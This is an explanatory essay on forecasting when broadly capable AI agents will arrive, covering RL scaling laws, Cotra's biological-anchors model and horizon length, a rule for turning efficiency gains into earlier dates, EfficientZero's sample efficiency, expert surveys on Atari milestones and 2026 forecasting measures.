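In October 2025, Ord expected perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5 from cheap increases in reinforcement learning. Models have improved a lot since then, most visibly on ARC-AGI-3. This is evidence against a general stall, but it doesn't refute Ord's estimate, because outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or longer reasoning.

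### Which game results carry over

In Hex, agents' ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of compute until they played perfectly, so the limit came from the game. The 8-billion-parameter language model levelled off near 65% on maths problems, even though they all have right answers, and a different training recipe or a larger model changed that limit. When a language model's score flattens, forecasters can therefore conclude that more of the same training won't help much, but not that the task is beyond such models.

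Part of the flattening could come from measuring a percentage, which can't exceed 100. Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem in games by using Elo. But a model's Elo rating would also level off if the model itself stopped improving.

The scaling laws for game agents have also predicted well over larger extrapolations. Zheng and colleagues extrapolated theirs by a factor of 100 in compute and overestimated playing strength by about 80 Elo points. For language models, Khatri and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of 2 for the small model and just under 3 for the large one. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reports that such predictions are more reliable for some training mixtures and test subjects than for others. The language-model studies also have no counterpart to the rule that a game agent's network should grow roughly as the square root of compute. Deriving one would require a law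 covering pretraining and reinforcement learning together, which Khatri and colleagues leave to future work.

In Hex, ten times the training replaces 15 times the search, but Ord estimates that ten times the reinforcement learning of a language model replaces only about three times the reasoning. The comparison depends largely on whether training includes pretraining. When reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, multiplying it by ten adds only 9% to total training compute, so training replaces reasoning at a far better rate than it replaces search in Hex. Once reinforcement learning accounts for most of total training compute, the rate is much worse than in Hex.

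Training on long tasks takes a lot of computation in both settings. Hilton and colleagues suspected that Dota 2 needed so much training because actions there take a long time to show results. In the maths experiments, a model may write 14,000 tokens before it gets one mark of right or wrong. If a task takes a million tokens, each mark requires at least 70 times as much computation. GRPO also gives every token in an attempt the same weight, so if an attempt contains a good idea but fails for another reason, the model becomes less likely to use that idea again. Many game agents reduce this problem by estimating the value of each situation along the way. The language-model scaling laws come from problems that a model answers in a single response, so they don't show how much more computation is needed for work that takes days and many actions.

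Variety also matters in both settings. Onoda and colleagues found that a model of games learned more from additional games than from additional recordings of the same ones. Within mathematics, Tan and colleagues found that repeating the same problems 25 times did no harm as long as the total amount of training stayed the same, but 100 repetitions led to overfitting. Their maths training brought little improvement in coding or science, and it made the larger models worse at logic puzzles. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, training on the same maths problems shifted the performance of Qwen and Gemma models in opposite directions on many other tasks.

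When Khatri and colleagues trained a model on maths and code together, it improved at both along predictable curves. A developer who wants a broadly capable agent may therefore have to supply training tasks for many kinds of work, and each kind needs a reliable way to check the result. Much office work has no score or answer to check against, unlike games and maths problems.

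## Turning an efficiency gain into an arrival date

Suppose a new method trains agents with a tenth of the compute. To work out how much sooner broadly capable agents would arrive, a forecaster needs to know how fast developers' compute is growing. To name a year, the forecaster also needs to know how much compute such an agent takes to train, which is much harder to estimate.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the best-known estimate in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). TAI is transformative AI, which would make the economy grow about ten times faster than before. She pictured a system that could do almost everything remote workers do, which is close to a broadly capable agent.

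### From a brain to a compute budget

Cotra starts from the human brain, which she estimates does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She assumes a transformative model would need ten times as much, to allow for networks being less well designed than brains. Existing networks do between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run, and a model working at human speed might run between 0.1 and 10 times a second. From these ranges she gets a central estimate of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

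The compute needed to train the model is then

$$C = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

Here *F* is the FLOP the model uses per subjective second (a second of experience at human speed), and *P* is its number of parameters. The term *KP*^α is the number of data points the model needs for training. Cotra's central values, based on how existing networks scale, are about 1,700 for *K* and 0.8 for α. *H* is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience that make up one data point.

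As an example, Cotra estimates what it would take to train a model that can pick up a new video game as quickly as a person. She assumes a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. A person takes hours to learn a game well, so she sets the horizon at one hour. The formula gives 65 billion data points of an hour each, or about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which she prices at $200 million in 2020. (Her report prints 10¹¹ in place of the parameter count, but the total follows from 3 billion.)

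EfficientZero learns each game from scratch, so it is not an example of such a model. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 come closer, but outsiders don't know how much compute its training took, so they can't use those results to check the estimate.

Cotra was unsure which comparison with biology to trust, so she worked out several.

| Starting point | Typical horizon | Median training compute |
|---|---|---|
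| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 32 seconds | 10³¹ FLOP |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 1 year | 10³⁸ FLOP |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 5 years | 3 × 10³³ FLOP |
| Computation in one human lifetime, adjusted upwards | | 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Computation in all animal brains since neurons evolved | | 10⁴¹ FLOP |

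The first three medians come from combining probability distributions. Simply multiplying her central values gives results 2 to 20 times higher.

The lifetime figure starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds. Cotra raises it a thousandfold, partly because existing models need far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime. She then gives less weight to amounts that companies could already afford, since somebody would probably have built the system by now if those amounts were enough, which raises the median to 10²⁸ FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, she spread 90% of her probability over these starting points and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them are far too low.

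To get a date, Cotra projected how quickly compute would get cheaper, how much developers would spend on one training run, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the compute needed. Her median year for affordable transformative AI was around 2050, but she warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the post that released the report, that the numbers were still very much in flux. Her colleague Holden Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful for setting bounds, as he explains in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

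### What a longer horizon costs

The medians for a brain-sized network differ by a factor of 10 million, almost entirely because of horizon length. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes Cotra defining this as the amount of data a model must process before it is clear whether a small change to the model has helped or hurt. Horizon length is a property of the training problem, unlike the similarly named time horizons from the research organisation METR, which measure the length of the tasks a trained model can complete.

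Longer horizons need more data because the results of an action get mixed up with the results of everything else. In the digit-naming task that Hilton and colleagues built, a choice affects only the reward for the current digit. They varied how many later rewards the training algorithm also credited to that choice, from a horizon of 1 step up to 256. The later rewards depend on other choices, so they only add noise. If each one adds the same amount of independent noise, the variance grows in proportion to their number, and so does the amount of experience needed to average it out. The experience needed to reach a given level of performance is then

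$$E(h) = a + b\,h$$

where *h* is the horizon, and *a* and *b* depend on the size of the network and the level of performance. Both their theory and their experiments gave this result.

Cotra's formula makes the experience needed proportional to the horizon, with no constant, so moving from a horizon of one second to one year multiplies the experience by 32 million. If the constant *a* is 100 times *b*, the same move multiplies it by only about 312,000. Doubling a ten-second horizon then adds 9% to the experience needed, while doubling a one-year horizon doubles it. Hilton and colleagues say it is unclear whether the constant is ever negligible in realistic tasks. Their analysis assumes that time steps are independent, which isn't true of most games, and leaves out the difficulty of finding any reward at all.

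They also considered how their other measurements affect Cotra's calculation. The exponent *e* relating the best model size to compute *C* was between about 0.4 and 0.8, a range that includes earlier results for language and image models. If model size grows as *C*ᵉ, experience grows as *C*¹⁻ᵉ, so Cotra's α equals (1 − *e*)/*e*. This makes α 0.25 when *e* is 0.8, 1 when *e* is 0.5, and 1.5 when *e* is 0.4. According to a comment on *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, that post allows a similar range for α, from 0.3 to 1.6.

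This range leaves the data requirement extremely uncertain. A brain-sized model in Cotra's sense has about 1,700 times as many parameters as GPT-3, the largest well-known language model of 2020. It needs 9 times as much data as GPT-3 if α is 0.3, and 150,000 times as much if α is 1.6.

Two tasks can need very different amounts of training even when they have the same exponent α. The 2,000-fold difference between Dota 2 and the simplest digit task is an extreme case, since small images need only about 20 times more training than text. A forecaster therefore can't use the amount of experience needed for one game to estimate the amount needed for office work.

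Most jobs also mix skills with different horizons. Cotra considers a simple model in which a fraction *q* of the training covers skills with the shortest horizon, the same fraction of what remains covers the next shortest, and so on, from one second up to 32 years. Lowering *q* from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the average horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, and nobody knows the right value.

Developers may also be able to shorten the horizon. A human supervisor can reward a step that is likely to help later, much as parents praise children for brushing their teeth. Developers can also teach a model short reasoning steps, have it combine many of them into a slow, careful decision, and then train it to reach that decision directly. Cotra gives MuZero's training on its own search results as an example. She expected such techniques to take years to develop, so she found a horizon of a few minutes more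 plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020.

### What changed after 2020

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She did so mainly because she had come to think that automating most machine-learning research would be enough for AI to be transformative, since the resulting systems could speed up everything that followed. Those systems might not need to learn new skills efficiently, and that need had been her main reason for expecting long horizons. She therefore gave significant weight to the possibility that a model trained much like GPT-3, with a horizon of about one second, would be enough if scaled up to roughly the size of a brain.

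She also found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much compute in 2020 as she had estimated. In the other direction, Hoffmann and colleagues' work on language models implied that data should grow in proportion to model size, making α 1 rather than 0.8. A model 1,700 times larger than GPT-3 would then need about 4.4 times as much data as it would with an α of 0.8.

One reader objected that a better way to train models should bring the date closer, not push it back. The answer depends on whether the forecast fixes the model's size or its performance. If the model must be as large as a brain, learning that large models need more data raises the estimate of total compute and pushes the date back. If only performance matters, developers can train a smaller model for longer and use less compute than they had expected, which brings the date closer.

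Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, concludes that Cotra's largest error was in the rate of progress. Effective compute is the amount of physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, had expected it to grow about 3.6 times a year. Epoch AI's estimates put the real rate at 10.7 times a year, with physical compute growing 3.6 times and algorithmic efficiency 3.0 times. When John Crox put the new rates into Davidson's model, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

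Many forecasters now use methods that don't involve the brain. *Now this is forecasting* describes Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which uses measured scaling laws to predict how performance will improve with compute. Another method extrapolates the length of the tasks that models can complete. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) assumes that this length doubles every 170 days and finds that models would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time after about four years. That is 8.6 doublings, or a 390-fold increase in task length. Compute doesn't appear in this calculation, so a more efficient training method changes the forecast only if it shortens the doubling time.

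### From a gain to a date

In a forecast based on compute, there is a simple rule for converting a gain into time saved. Let effective compute be *E*₀ today and grow by a factor *g* each year, and let *R* be the amount a broadly capable agent requires. Developers reach it after *t* years, when *E*₀*g*ᵗ = *R*, so

$$t = \frac{\log(R/E_0)}{\log g}$$

A one-off gain of *k* divides the requirement by *k*. The new date is earlier by

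$$\Delta t = \frac{\log k}{\log g}$$

The compute requirement cancels out, so a tenfold efficiency gain saves the same time whether the agent needs 10²⁸ FLOP or 10³⁸. For example, if physical compute grows fivefold each year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, *g* is 15. A tenfold gain then saves log 10 / log 15 = 0.85 years, or about 10 months.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Time saved by a tenfold gain | Time to close a million-fold gap |
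|---|---|---|
| 3.6 times, as Cotra expected | 22 months | 10.8 years |
| 10.7 times, the later estimate | 12 months | 5.8 years |
| 15 times (compute 5, algorithms 3) | 10 months | 5.1 years |
| 30 times (compute 5, algorithms 6) | 8 months | 4.1 years |

A lasting increase in the rate of progress shortens the wait by a fixed proportion, so it saves more time when the wait is longer. If algorithms improve sixfold a year instead of threefold, the wait shrinks by about a fifth. Over a million-fold gap this saves about a year, as much as a one-off 17-fold gain. Over a trillion-fold gap it saves about two years, while the one-off gain still saves only one. The same rule reproduces most of the change in Davidson's forecast. Counting from 2020, raising yearly growth from 3.6-fold to 10.7-fold shortens his 23-year wait to 12.4 years, which moves the date from 2043 to 2032.

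The fivefold annual growth in compute is a round number, somewhat above the 3.6 in Astral Codex Ten's table. The rate for algorithms is more uncertain. The 16-month halving time from image recognition is an improvement of 1.7 times a year. Cotra assumed about 1.3, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on a task nobody can yet do. Astral Codex Ten makes nearly the opposite argument, that progress looks slow on easy tasks because researchers have already found the simple improvements. It says the measured rate can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task. If compute grows 3.6 times a year, a tenfold efficiency gain brings the arrival date forward by 18 months if algorithms improve 1.3 times a year, and by 9 months if they improve 6 times.

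Growth may also slow, and each gain would then save more time. Redwood Research expected the growth of compute to start slowing within about four years. If physical compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a tenfold gain would save 25 months.

The same rule can be applied to uncertainties in the requirement. With effective compute growing 10.7 times a year, raising α from 0.3 to 1.6 moves the arrival date by about 4 years, and raising the average horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years moves it by about 5. A tenfold efficiency gain moves it by only one year, but that gain can be measured.

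For game agents, the hardest part is finding the right *k*, which has to be a gain in compute. EfficientZero needs 1/500 as much play as DQN, and using 500 as *k*, with *g* at 15, would give a saving of 2.3 years. But EfficientZero also uses a lot of compute on imagined play, so its gain in compute could be much smaller than 500, or even a loss. If an improvement changes the exponent of the scaling law, *k* also depends on scale, and the forecaster needs the value of *k* for an agent far larger than any that has played Atari.

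A 500-fold gain would be the right number to use if experience were the bottleneck. A comment on the *Draft report* points out that a forecaster who believes experience is the bottleneck can keep Cotra's framework and replace the trend in compute with a trend in data gathering. If the hours of experience collected by a company's robots doubled every year, needing 500 times less experience would save about nine years.

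### Scaling up EfficientZero

Soon after EfficientZero appeared, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether it would eventually become generally intelligent if someone kept scaling it up by orders of magnitude in every way. He saw no obstacle in principle, but added that the same was probably true of many designs and didn't mean much in practice. A rough calculation shows how much compute this might take.

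EfficientZero trained for 7 hours on four GPUs, or about 100,000 GPU-seconds, per game. Ye and colleagues don't name the GPUs. If each ran at 10¹³ FLOP per second, around a third of the peak speed of a good consumer card at the time, training used about 10¹⁸ FLOP per game. This estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Kokotajlo's own guess of 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second of play implies 3.6 × 10¹⁸.

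A person who is awake for 16 hours a day has about 175,000 waking hours in thirty years, or 88,000 times two hours. The table shows the compute needed to give EfficientZero that much experience.

| What grows 88,000-fold | Training compute |
|---|---|
| Experience only | about 10²³ FLOP |
| Experience and model size | about 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Experience, model size and search | about 7 × 10³² FLOP |

All three rows assume that the agent still does the same amount of training on each step of experience. The first also assumes that a network just large enough for one Atari game could absorb thirty years of life, which is hard to believe. The second keeps the search at 50 simulations per move and assumes that model size and experience should grow at the same rate, which is roughly what Zheng and colleagues measured, but in agents that didn't plan. The third scales up everything, including the search,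 which rises to 4.4 million simulations per move, although the Atari results suggest that most of the extra search would be wasted.

The agent in the middle row would use surprisingly close to the compute per second of a human brain. EfficientZero uses about 3 × 10⁹ FLOP to choose a move and makes 15 moves a second, so it plays at around 5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. A network 88,000 times larger would play at about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, between Cotra's figures for the brain and for a transformative model. The training total also matches her lifetime estimate of 10²⁸ FLOP, partly by coincidence and partly because both calculations assume that an agent can learn enough from roughly one human lifetime of experience.

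Cotra doubted that assumption. OpenAI's Dota 2 agent had trained on the equivalent of 200 lifetimes, and DeepMind's StarCraft agent on 10,000. Babies also start with brains that evolution may have prepared for faces, language and the movement of objects. Training the scaled-up agent would take 10³⁰ FLOP if it needed 100 lifetimes of experience and a network of the same size, or 10³² if the network also had to grow 100-fold.

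A reply to Kokotajlo instead estimated the model size from the complexity of the world. Drawing a realistic three-dimensional scene takes a GPU about 10⁸ times as much computation as drawing an Atari game, so a model that predicts the real world might have to be 10⁸ times larger. With thirty years of experience, that gives about 10³¹ FLOP. The premise that model size scales with drawing computation is questionable, because MuZero and related agents aren't trained to predict every detail of the screen.

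At Cotra's corrected 2020 price of around 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, 10²³ FLOP would cost about $100,000 and 10²⁸ about $10 billion. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, it takes a little over four years to get from the smaller amount to the larger. So even if thirty years of experience were enough, the arrival date would depend heavily on how large the network has to be.

### Where the calculation breaks

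An efficiency gain measured in games may not carry over to all of a language model's training. Suppose a new method makes reinforcement learning ten times more efficient but does nothing for pretraining. If reinforcement learning takes half of all training compute, the total falls to 55% of what it was. That is a 1.8-fold gain, which brings the arrival date forward by less than three months if *g* is 15. If reinforcement learning takes as small a share as it did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the gain is 1.03-fold and the date moves by four or five days. These figures somewhat understate the benefit, because developers would respond by doing more reinforcement learning. But the method might also not work on language models at all, since much of EfficientZero's advantage comes from predicting a small, regular world that it can search with little compute.

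Agents also need tasks to practise on, however much compute is available. Cotra's estimates assume that developers have all the data and training environments they need. EfficientZero could benefit from thirty years of experience only if someone supplied thirty years of varied situations with rewards, since playing Breakout for that long would teach it only to play Breakout. If engineers need until 2035 to build realistic environments for office work, a tenfold reduction in the compute required in 2027 won't bring the arrival date forward by 10 months, and may not bring it forward at all.

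Slow feedback limits training in a similar way. A simulated game can run thousands of times faster than real time, but a company has to wait until next year to learn whether a product will still sell then. A single agent running nonstop in real time would need 20 years to accumulate 175,000 hours of experience. A thousand copies could finish those hours between them in just over a week, but none would see any consequence that takes longer than that to appear. Imagined experience doesn't avoid the wait, because the model first needs real examples of those consequences.

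Slow feedback doesn't always require long training, though. Cotra points out that an agent may only need to act at the beginning and then wait for the result, and waiting takes little compute. Long-term skills may also be simple enough to learn from a few examples. OpenAI's Dota 2 agent beat strong players with a horizon of about two minutes, much shorter than a game, because its skill in combat made up for its mediocre strategy.

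The easiest mistake is to count a gain twice. The threefold yearly improvement in algorithms comes from new methods, so a forecast that uses this rate already includes a tenfold gain about every 2.1 years. Suppose a new method makes training ten times more efficient and accounts for all the progress in two years. The forecast would have included a ninefold gain over that time, so only the remaining factor of 1.11 is extra, and it brings the date forward by two weeks instead of 10 months. Dorner, who had measured the trend in sample efficiency, commented when EfficientZero came out that it was somewhat better than expected for that year but not extremely far off trend.

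## What forecasters inferred from game results, and what happened

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a mid-2016 survey, five years before EfficientZero, of what 352 machine-learning researchers expected of AI. One of its 32 milestones, often called Atari fifty, required an agent to outperform human novices on half of Atari games after 20 minutes of practice, with no game-specific knowledge. DQN already beat professional testers on 47% of games, but only after hundreds of hours of practice.

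### The Atari fifty forecast

Later commentators usually quote 2021 as the median forecast. That date comes from respondents who were asked to name the years by which the chance of success would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and who answered 2018, 2021 and 2026. Other respondents estimated the probability of success within fixed numbers of years, and they gave a 25% chance that it would take 20 years or more. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave a median of 6.6 years, or about the end of 2022. Only 33 people answered this question, so the difference between 2021 and 2022 means little.

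As far as later graders could tell, nobody achieved Atari fifty by either date. Rethink Priorities' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* lists it as not achieved by February 2023, and Scott Alexander reached the same verdict in *Through a Glass Darkly*. Both looked for a public result, but the respondents had forecast when a well-funded lab could do it within a year if it chose to, so a lab might have been able to do it and never tried.

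EfficientZero's scores give some idea of how far away the target was. Twenty minutes of play is 18,000 environment steps, or 18% of what Atari 100k allows. If EfficientZero's median score rose linearly to its final 116%, it was at about 21% of the testers' level after 20 minutes. The same assumption gives about 23% for EfficientZero V2, whose final median was 129%. Both medians come from 26 of the easier games.

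The question didn't define "novice", so whether 21% beats one depends on the definition. When people played four Atari games for 15 minutes each, they beat random play within the first minute and reached expert level in three of the games. These results use each player's best score so far, which somewhat overstates how well they played. Even so, a person with 20 minutes of practice would probably beat the agent in most games.

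A pretrained model such as GPT-6 Astra might do better today, but it would be hard to show that the model had no knowledge specific to the game.

### Always five years away

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* repeated almost all the questions with mostly new respondents. The median forecast for Atari fifty moved from 2021 to 2027, so it was again five years away.

Alexander suspects that many respondents had no detailed picture of the problem and chose a number of years that sounded reasonable. Someone who takes "hard but not impossible" to mean about five years away would answer five years in both 2016 and 2022. Over the six years between surveys, the typical forecast across all the milestones moved three years later, while the forecast for Atari fifty moved six years later. The 2022 respondents also expected AI to become good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027,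 although a program called Pluribus had beaten top players in 2019.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked again in autumn 2023 and received around 250 answers per task (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They mention Atari fifty as a task that would require substantial progress in sample efficiency, and their respondents thought AI would more likely than not achieve it within ten years. Estimates were about 1.6 years sooner than in 2022, but the margin of error runs from 0.4 years later to 3.6 years sooner, so opinion may not have changed.

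### The harder milestone came first

In 2016, Grace and colleagues also asked researchers when an agent would outperform professional testers on all Atari games, with no limit on practice. The combined median was 8.8 years, compared with 6.6 for Atari fifty, so researchers expected agents to learn quickly before they mastered every game. Agents mastered every game first, because developers found it easier to give them more practice than to reduce the amount they needed. In March 2020, DeepMind announced that Agent57 had beaten the human baseline on all 57 games in the usual set.

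Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, concluded that the all-games milestone had probably become feasible, years ahead of the forecast. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) also counts it as achieved, but Rethink Priorities and Alexander don't. The forecast date is also uncertain, because the respondents' median falls in early 2025, 2026 or late 2033 depending on how one combines their answers. That range of more than eight years is far larger than the roughly 10 months by which a tenfold efficiency gain brings forward a compute-based forecast.

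The 2016 respondents did better on the list as a whole. By Rethink Priorities' count, they expected about 9 of the 32 milestones by early 2023, and 10 had happened. Language models improved at writing text and code faster than the respondents expected, while progress in games and robotics was slower. The count was a quick exercise that relied on one person's judgement of each milestone, but its result for games matches what happened with Atari fifty, where the respondents were too optimistic about learning from little play.

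### How people read EfficientZero

When EfficientZero appeared in late 2021, some people concluded that it had removed one of the strongest arguments against deep learning, the long-standing criticism that neural networks need far too much data to lead to general intelligence. EfficientZero's result suggested that few new ideas were still missing. One commenter called planning with a learned model the right path to general intelligence, and considered the field's work on language and image models a distraction that had delayed progress by a couple of years.

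Dorner thought the result was only somewhat ahead of trend. Another commenter doubted that the trend was a good guide, because it included agents that weren't designed to learn from little gameplay.

A third group argued that sample efficiency in Atari wasn't what mattered. One of them had expected agents to take decades to become as data-efficient as people. After EfficientZero, he decided that data efficiency wasn't quite what he cared about, because the agent had achieved it by searching through huge numbers of short action sequences. He admitted that this sounded like moving the goalposts, and to some extent it was, since his forecast was about data. But his objection has some support, because the agent simulates a lot of play for each real step.

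Paul Christiano, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, discounted the result for a different reason. He thought that reaching this level in Atari mostly required learning to see. People can already see when they start a game, so an agent that learns to see from 100,000 steps of Pong is doing something that people never do and that has little economic use.

### From two hours to a career

One commenter cited EfficientZero's result in an argument about much longer tasks. He disputed the view that agents would master short tasks by about 2030 but long ones only in the 2040s, because each example of a long task takes so much experience.

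EfficientZero's two hours of Atari contain about 1,000 seven-second clips. If 1,000 examples are enough for any task, and each example of a very demanding task takes 20,000 hours, twice as long as people usually practise anything, an agent would need 20 million hours of experience to learn that task. This is 10 million times what EfficientZero had. EfficientZero trained for about a day on $10,000 of hardware. A project in 2030 that spent $10 billion on hardware and ran it for 100 days would have 100 million times as much compute, or 10 billion times if hardware had also become 100 times cheaper. The larger figure would be enough for the extra experience and a network 1,000 times larger.

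The weak assumption is that 1,000 examples are always enough. In Cotra's formula, the number of examples grows with model size to the power 0.8, so a network 1,000 times larger needs about 250 times as many. The project would then need about 250 times as much compute as it has. It would have enough compute to train a smaller network, but that network might not be able to learn the task.

Another objection was that the right examples may not exist. Someone training an agent to write original research could easily collect finished articles, but these don't record how the writers worked out what to say. A network trained on them might learn their insights without learning how to reach new ones. The commenter replied that a company could train a chatbot on months-long conversations with millions of users and reward it based on how satisfied they said they were. That would supply plenty of examples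 but take years.

### Was it a jump?

In November 2021, Christiano discussed EfficientZero with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also works on the risks of advanced AI. They disagree about how suddenly transformative AI will arrive. Christiano expects gradual progress wherever many people are working on something valuable, while Yudkowsky thinks a sudden leap is quite possible. Yudkowsky initially thought EfficientZero refuted Christiano's view as applied to current AI, if the claims about it were true.

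Yudkowsky and Christiano first had to agree on how to measure EfficientZero's improvement. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, noted that its mean score was 2.7 times the previous best and its median score 2.8 times. Yudkowsky replied that a ratio of scores meant little, and asked how much more play the previous best agent would need to catch up. Christiano agreed that this was the natural unit.

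Nobody knew how much more play MuZero would need to match EfficientZero. Ye and colleagues reported that EfficientZero used 500 times less data, but they were comparing it with DQN, an agent from 2015. The writer Gwern made a rough estimate for MuZero with reanalysis. He read scores of about 50% for MuZero and 190% for EfficientZero off a chart, assumed that both were still rising in a straight line, and concluded that MuZero would need 3.8 times as much play.

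The choice of baseline matters because a jump is an improvement that is large for the time it took, and the factor of 500 includes nearly seven years of other people's work. The table applies Gwern's straight-line assumption to the published scores of MuZero and SPR, and lists how much time had passed since each agent appeared.

| EfficientZero compared with | Reduction in play | Time since that agent | Implied doubling time |
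|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 500 times | 81 months | 9 months |
| MuZero with reanalysis | 3.4 to 5.1 times | 24 months | 10 to 14 months |
| SPR | 2.7 to 2.8 times | 16 months | 11 months |

Given the time each took, the 500-fold and 3.8-fold improvements imply almost the same doubling time, close to the 11 months Dorner measured at DQN's level. SPR is the fairest baseline because it was the best earlier agent on this benchmark.

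The straight-line assumption matters a great deal, though. Learning curves usually flatten, and an agent on a flattening curve needs more extra play to catch up. If scores grew with the square root of play, SPR would need 7 or 8 times as much play instead of 2.7, and the doubling time would be about five and a half months, twice as fast as the trend. To find the actual multiple, someone would have to train SPR until it matched EfficientZero, and SPR might level off first.

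Christiano guessed that sample efficiency had improved about fourfold in one year, twofold in the next and fourfold in the year of EfficientZero, though he suspected the last figure was too low. He didn't find this very surprising, because few people had worked on the problem, MuZero wasn't designed for so little play, and EfficientZero mostly combined MuZero's search with the kind of prediction SPR already used. Beth Barnes, another participant, said training the model to predict the next observed state seemed obvious, and that people had been discussing it since about 2018. Christiano said he would have been more surprised if DeepMind had tried hard to learn Atari from little play and failed.

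Yudkowsky answered that the example was still relevant despite the neglect, because the final step to general intelligence might also come from a neglected area. In his analogy, an investor who wanted faster cheetahs would have studied falcons and ignored humans, because human intelligence didn't produce anything faster than a cheetah until very late. A technology can therefore be the most important one for a long time without being the best at anything people pay for.

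Christiano accepted that his view depended on this not happening. He expected investors to notice a promising approach well before it became the best, and anything close to transformative AI to attract far more work than language models did in 2021. He considered EfficientZero relatively neglected. He said he would be really surprised if the Atari paper became a crucial ingredient in making robots work.

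### What came instead

The most capable broad agents of 2026 were developed from language models, which had already attracted far more money and people than research on learning Atari games with little practice. Christiano was right about this, and the commenter who called language models a distraction was wrong. EfficientZero's direct successors have mostly stayed with Atari and simulated robots. This doesn't settle the larger dispute, because a sudden advance can still happen in a crowded field.

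The people who thought data would stop being an obstacle were partly right, but the reason was pretraining, not networks that learn efficiently from scratch. Astra, a heavily pretrained model, learns unfamiliar puzzle games in few actions. NYU's *Humans Can Still Beat AI at Video Games* describes research by Julian Togelius, who found that people still learn unfamiliar video games far faster than any AI model. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 contradict this for turn-based puzzles, but not for games that also require quick reactions.

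Surveys of AI researchers suggest that game results had little effect on their expectations. In 2016, respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2061 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. AlphaZero, MuZero, Agent57 and EfficientZero appeared before the 2022 survey, in which the date was 2060. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were then released, and in the 2023 survey the date was 2047. The 2023 survey drew on more conferences, but Grace and colleagues found that this made no notable difference.

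The same researchers gave much later dates when asked about occupations instead of tasks. Their median date for automating every occupation was 2164 in the 2022 survey and 2116 in the 2023 survey. Forecasts that depend this much on wording can't show how many years any particular result should add to or subtract from a timeline.

### Montezuma's Revenge as a condition for general AI

Metaculus, a website where thousands of people make forecasts and earn points for accuracy, still includes an Atari game in its best-known question on "weakly general AI". According to Alexander, a single system has to do well on the SAT (an American university entrance exam), interpret ambiguous sentences, learn the game Montezuma's Revenge from a limited amount of play, pass a Turing test and explain its choices to the judges. A harder question on general AI instead requires a system to give expert-level answers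 on any subject, succeed in programming interviews and assemble a Lego set.

In August 2025, the median date for the weaker question was April 2027. By 26 July 2026, it was August 2028, according to Metaculus's list of questions on general AI. The expected wait had grown from about 20 months to 25, although language models had improved greatly in between. The median for the harder question was October 2032.

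The conditions themselves may explain part of the delay. A single system has to meet all of them, so the date depends on whichever is met last. Somebody also has to run the tests, and a company selling a coding assistant has little reason to test how quickly it learns a 1984 video game. If the question stays open, the main reason may be that nobody has tested a system that could pass.

Metaculus forecasts have a reasonable record on AI, but a better one on other subjects. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. The forecasts scored better than a simple formula based on past frequencies, by 1.25 on all questions and 0.88 on the AI questions. The margin may be smaller on AI only because those questions were harder.

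### Forecasts in 2026

Forecasters now rely mostly on measures of useful work, and none of the three most common ones includes a game.

The first is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and later estimates are closer to four months. Kokotajlo, who asked in 2021 what would happen if someone scaled up EfficientZero, now uses this trend. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), he, Lifland and Halstead give a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months. But the tests have few tasks long enough to challenge newer models, and METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable.

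Another question is how much AI helps programmers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May. That is the company's own figure, and more code doesn't always mean more finished software. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

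Revenue is harder to inflate than a test score by training on the test. Sherwood News reported in 2026 that OpenAI's annualized revenue had grown from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025. But revenue also depends on prices, marketing and how quickly customers change their habits.

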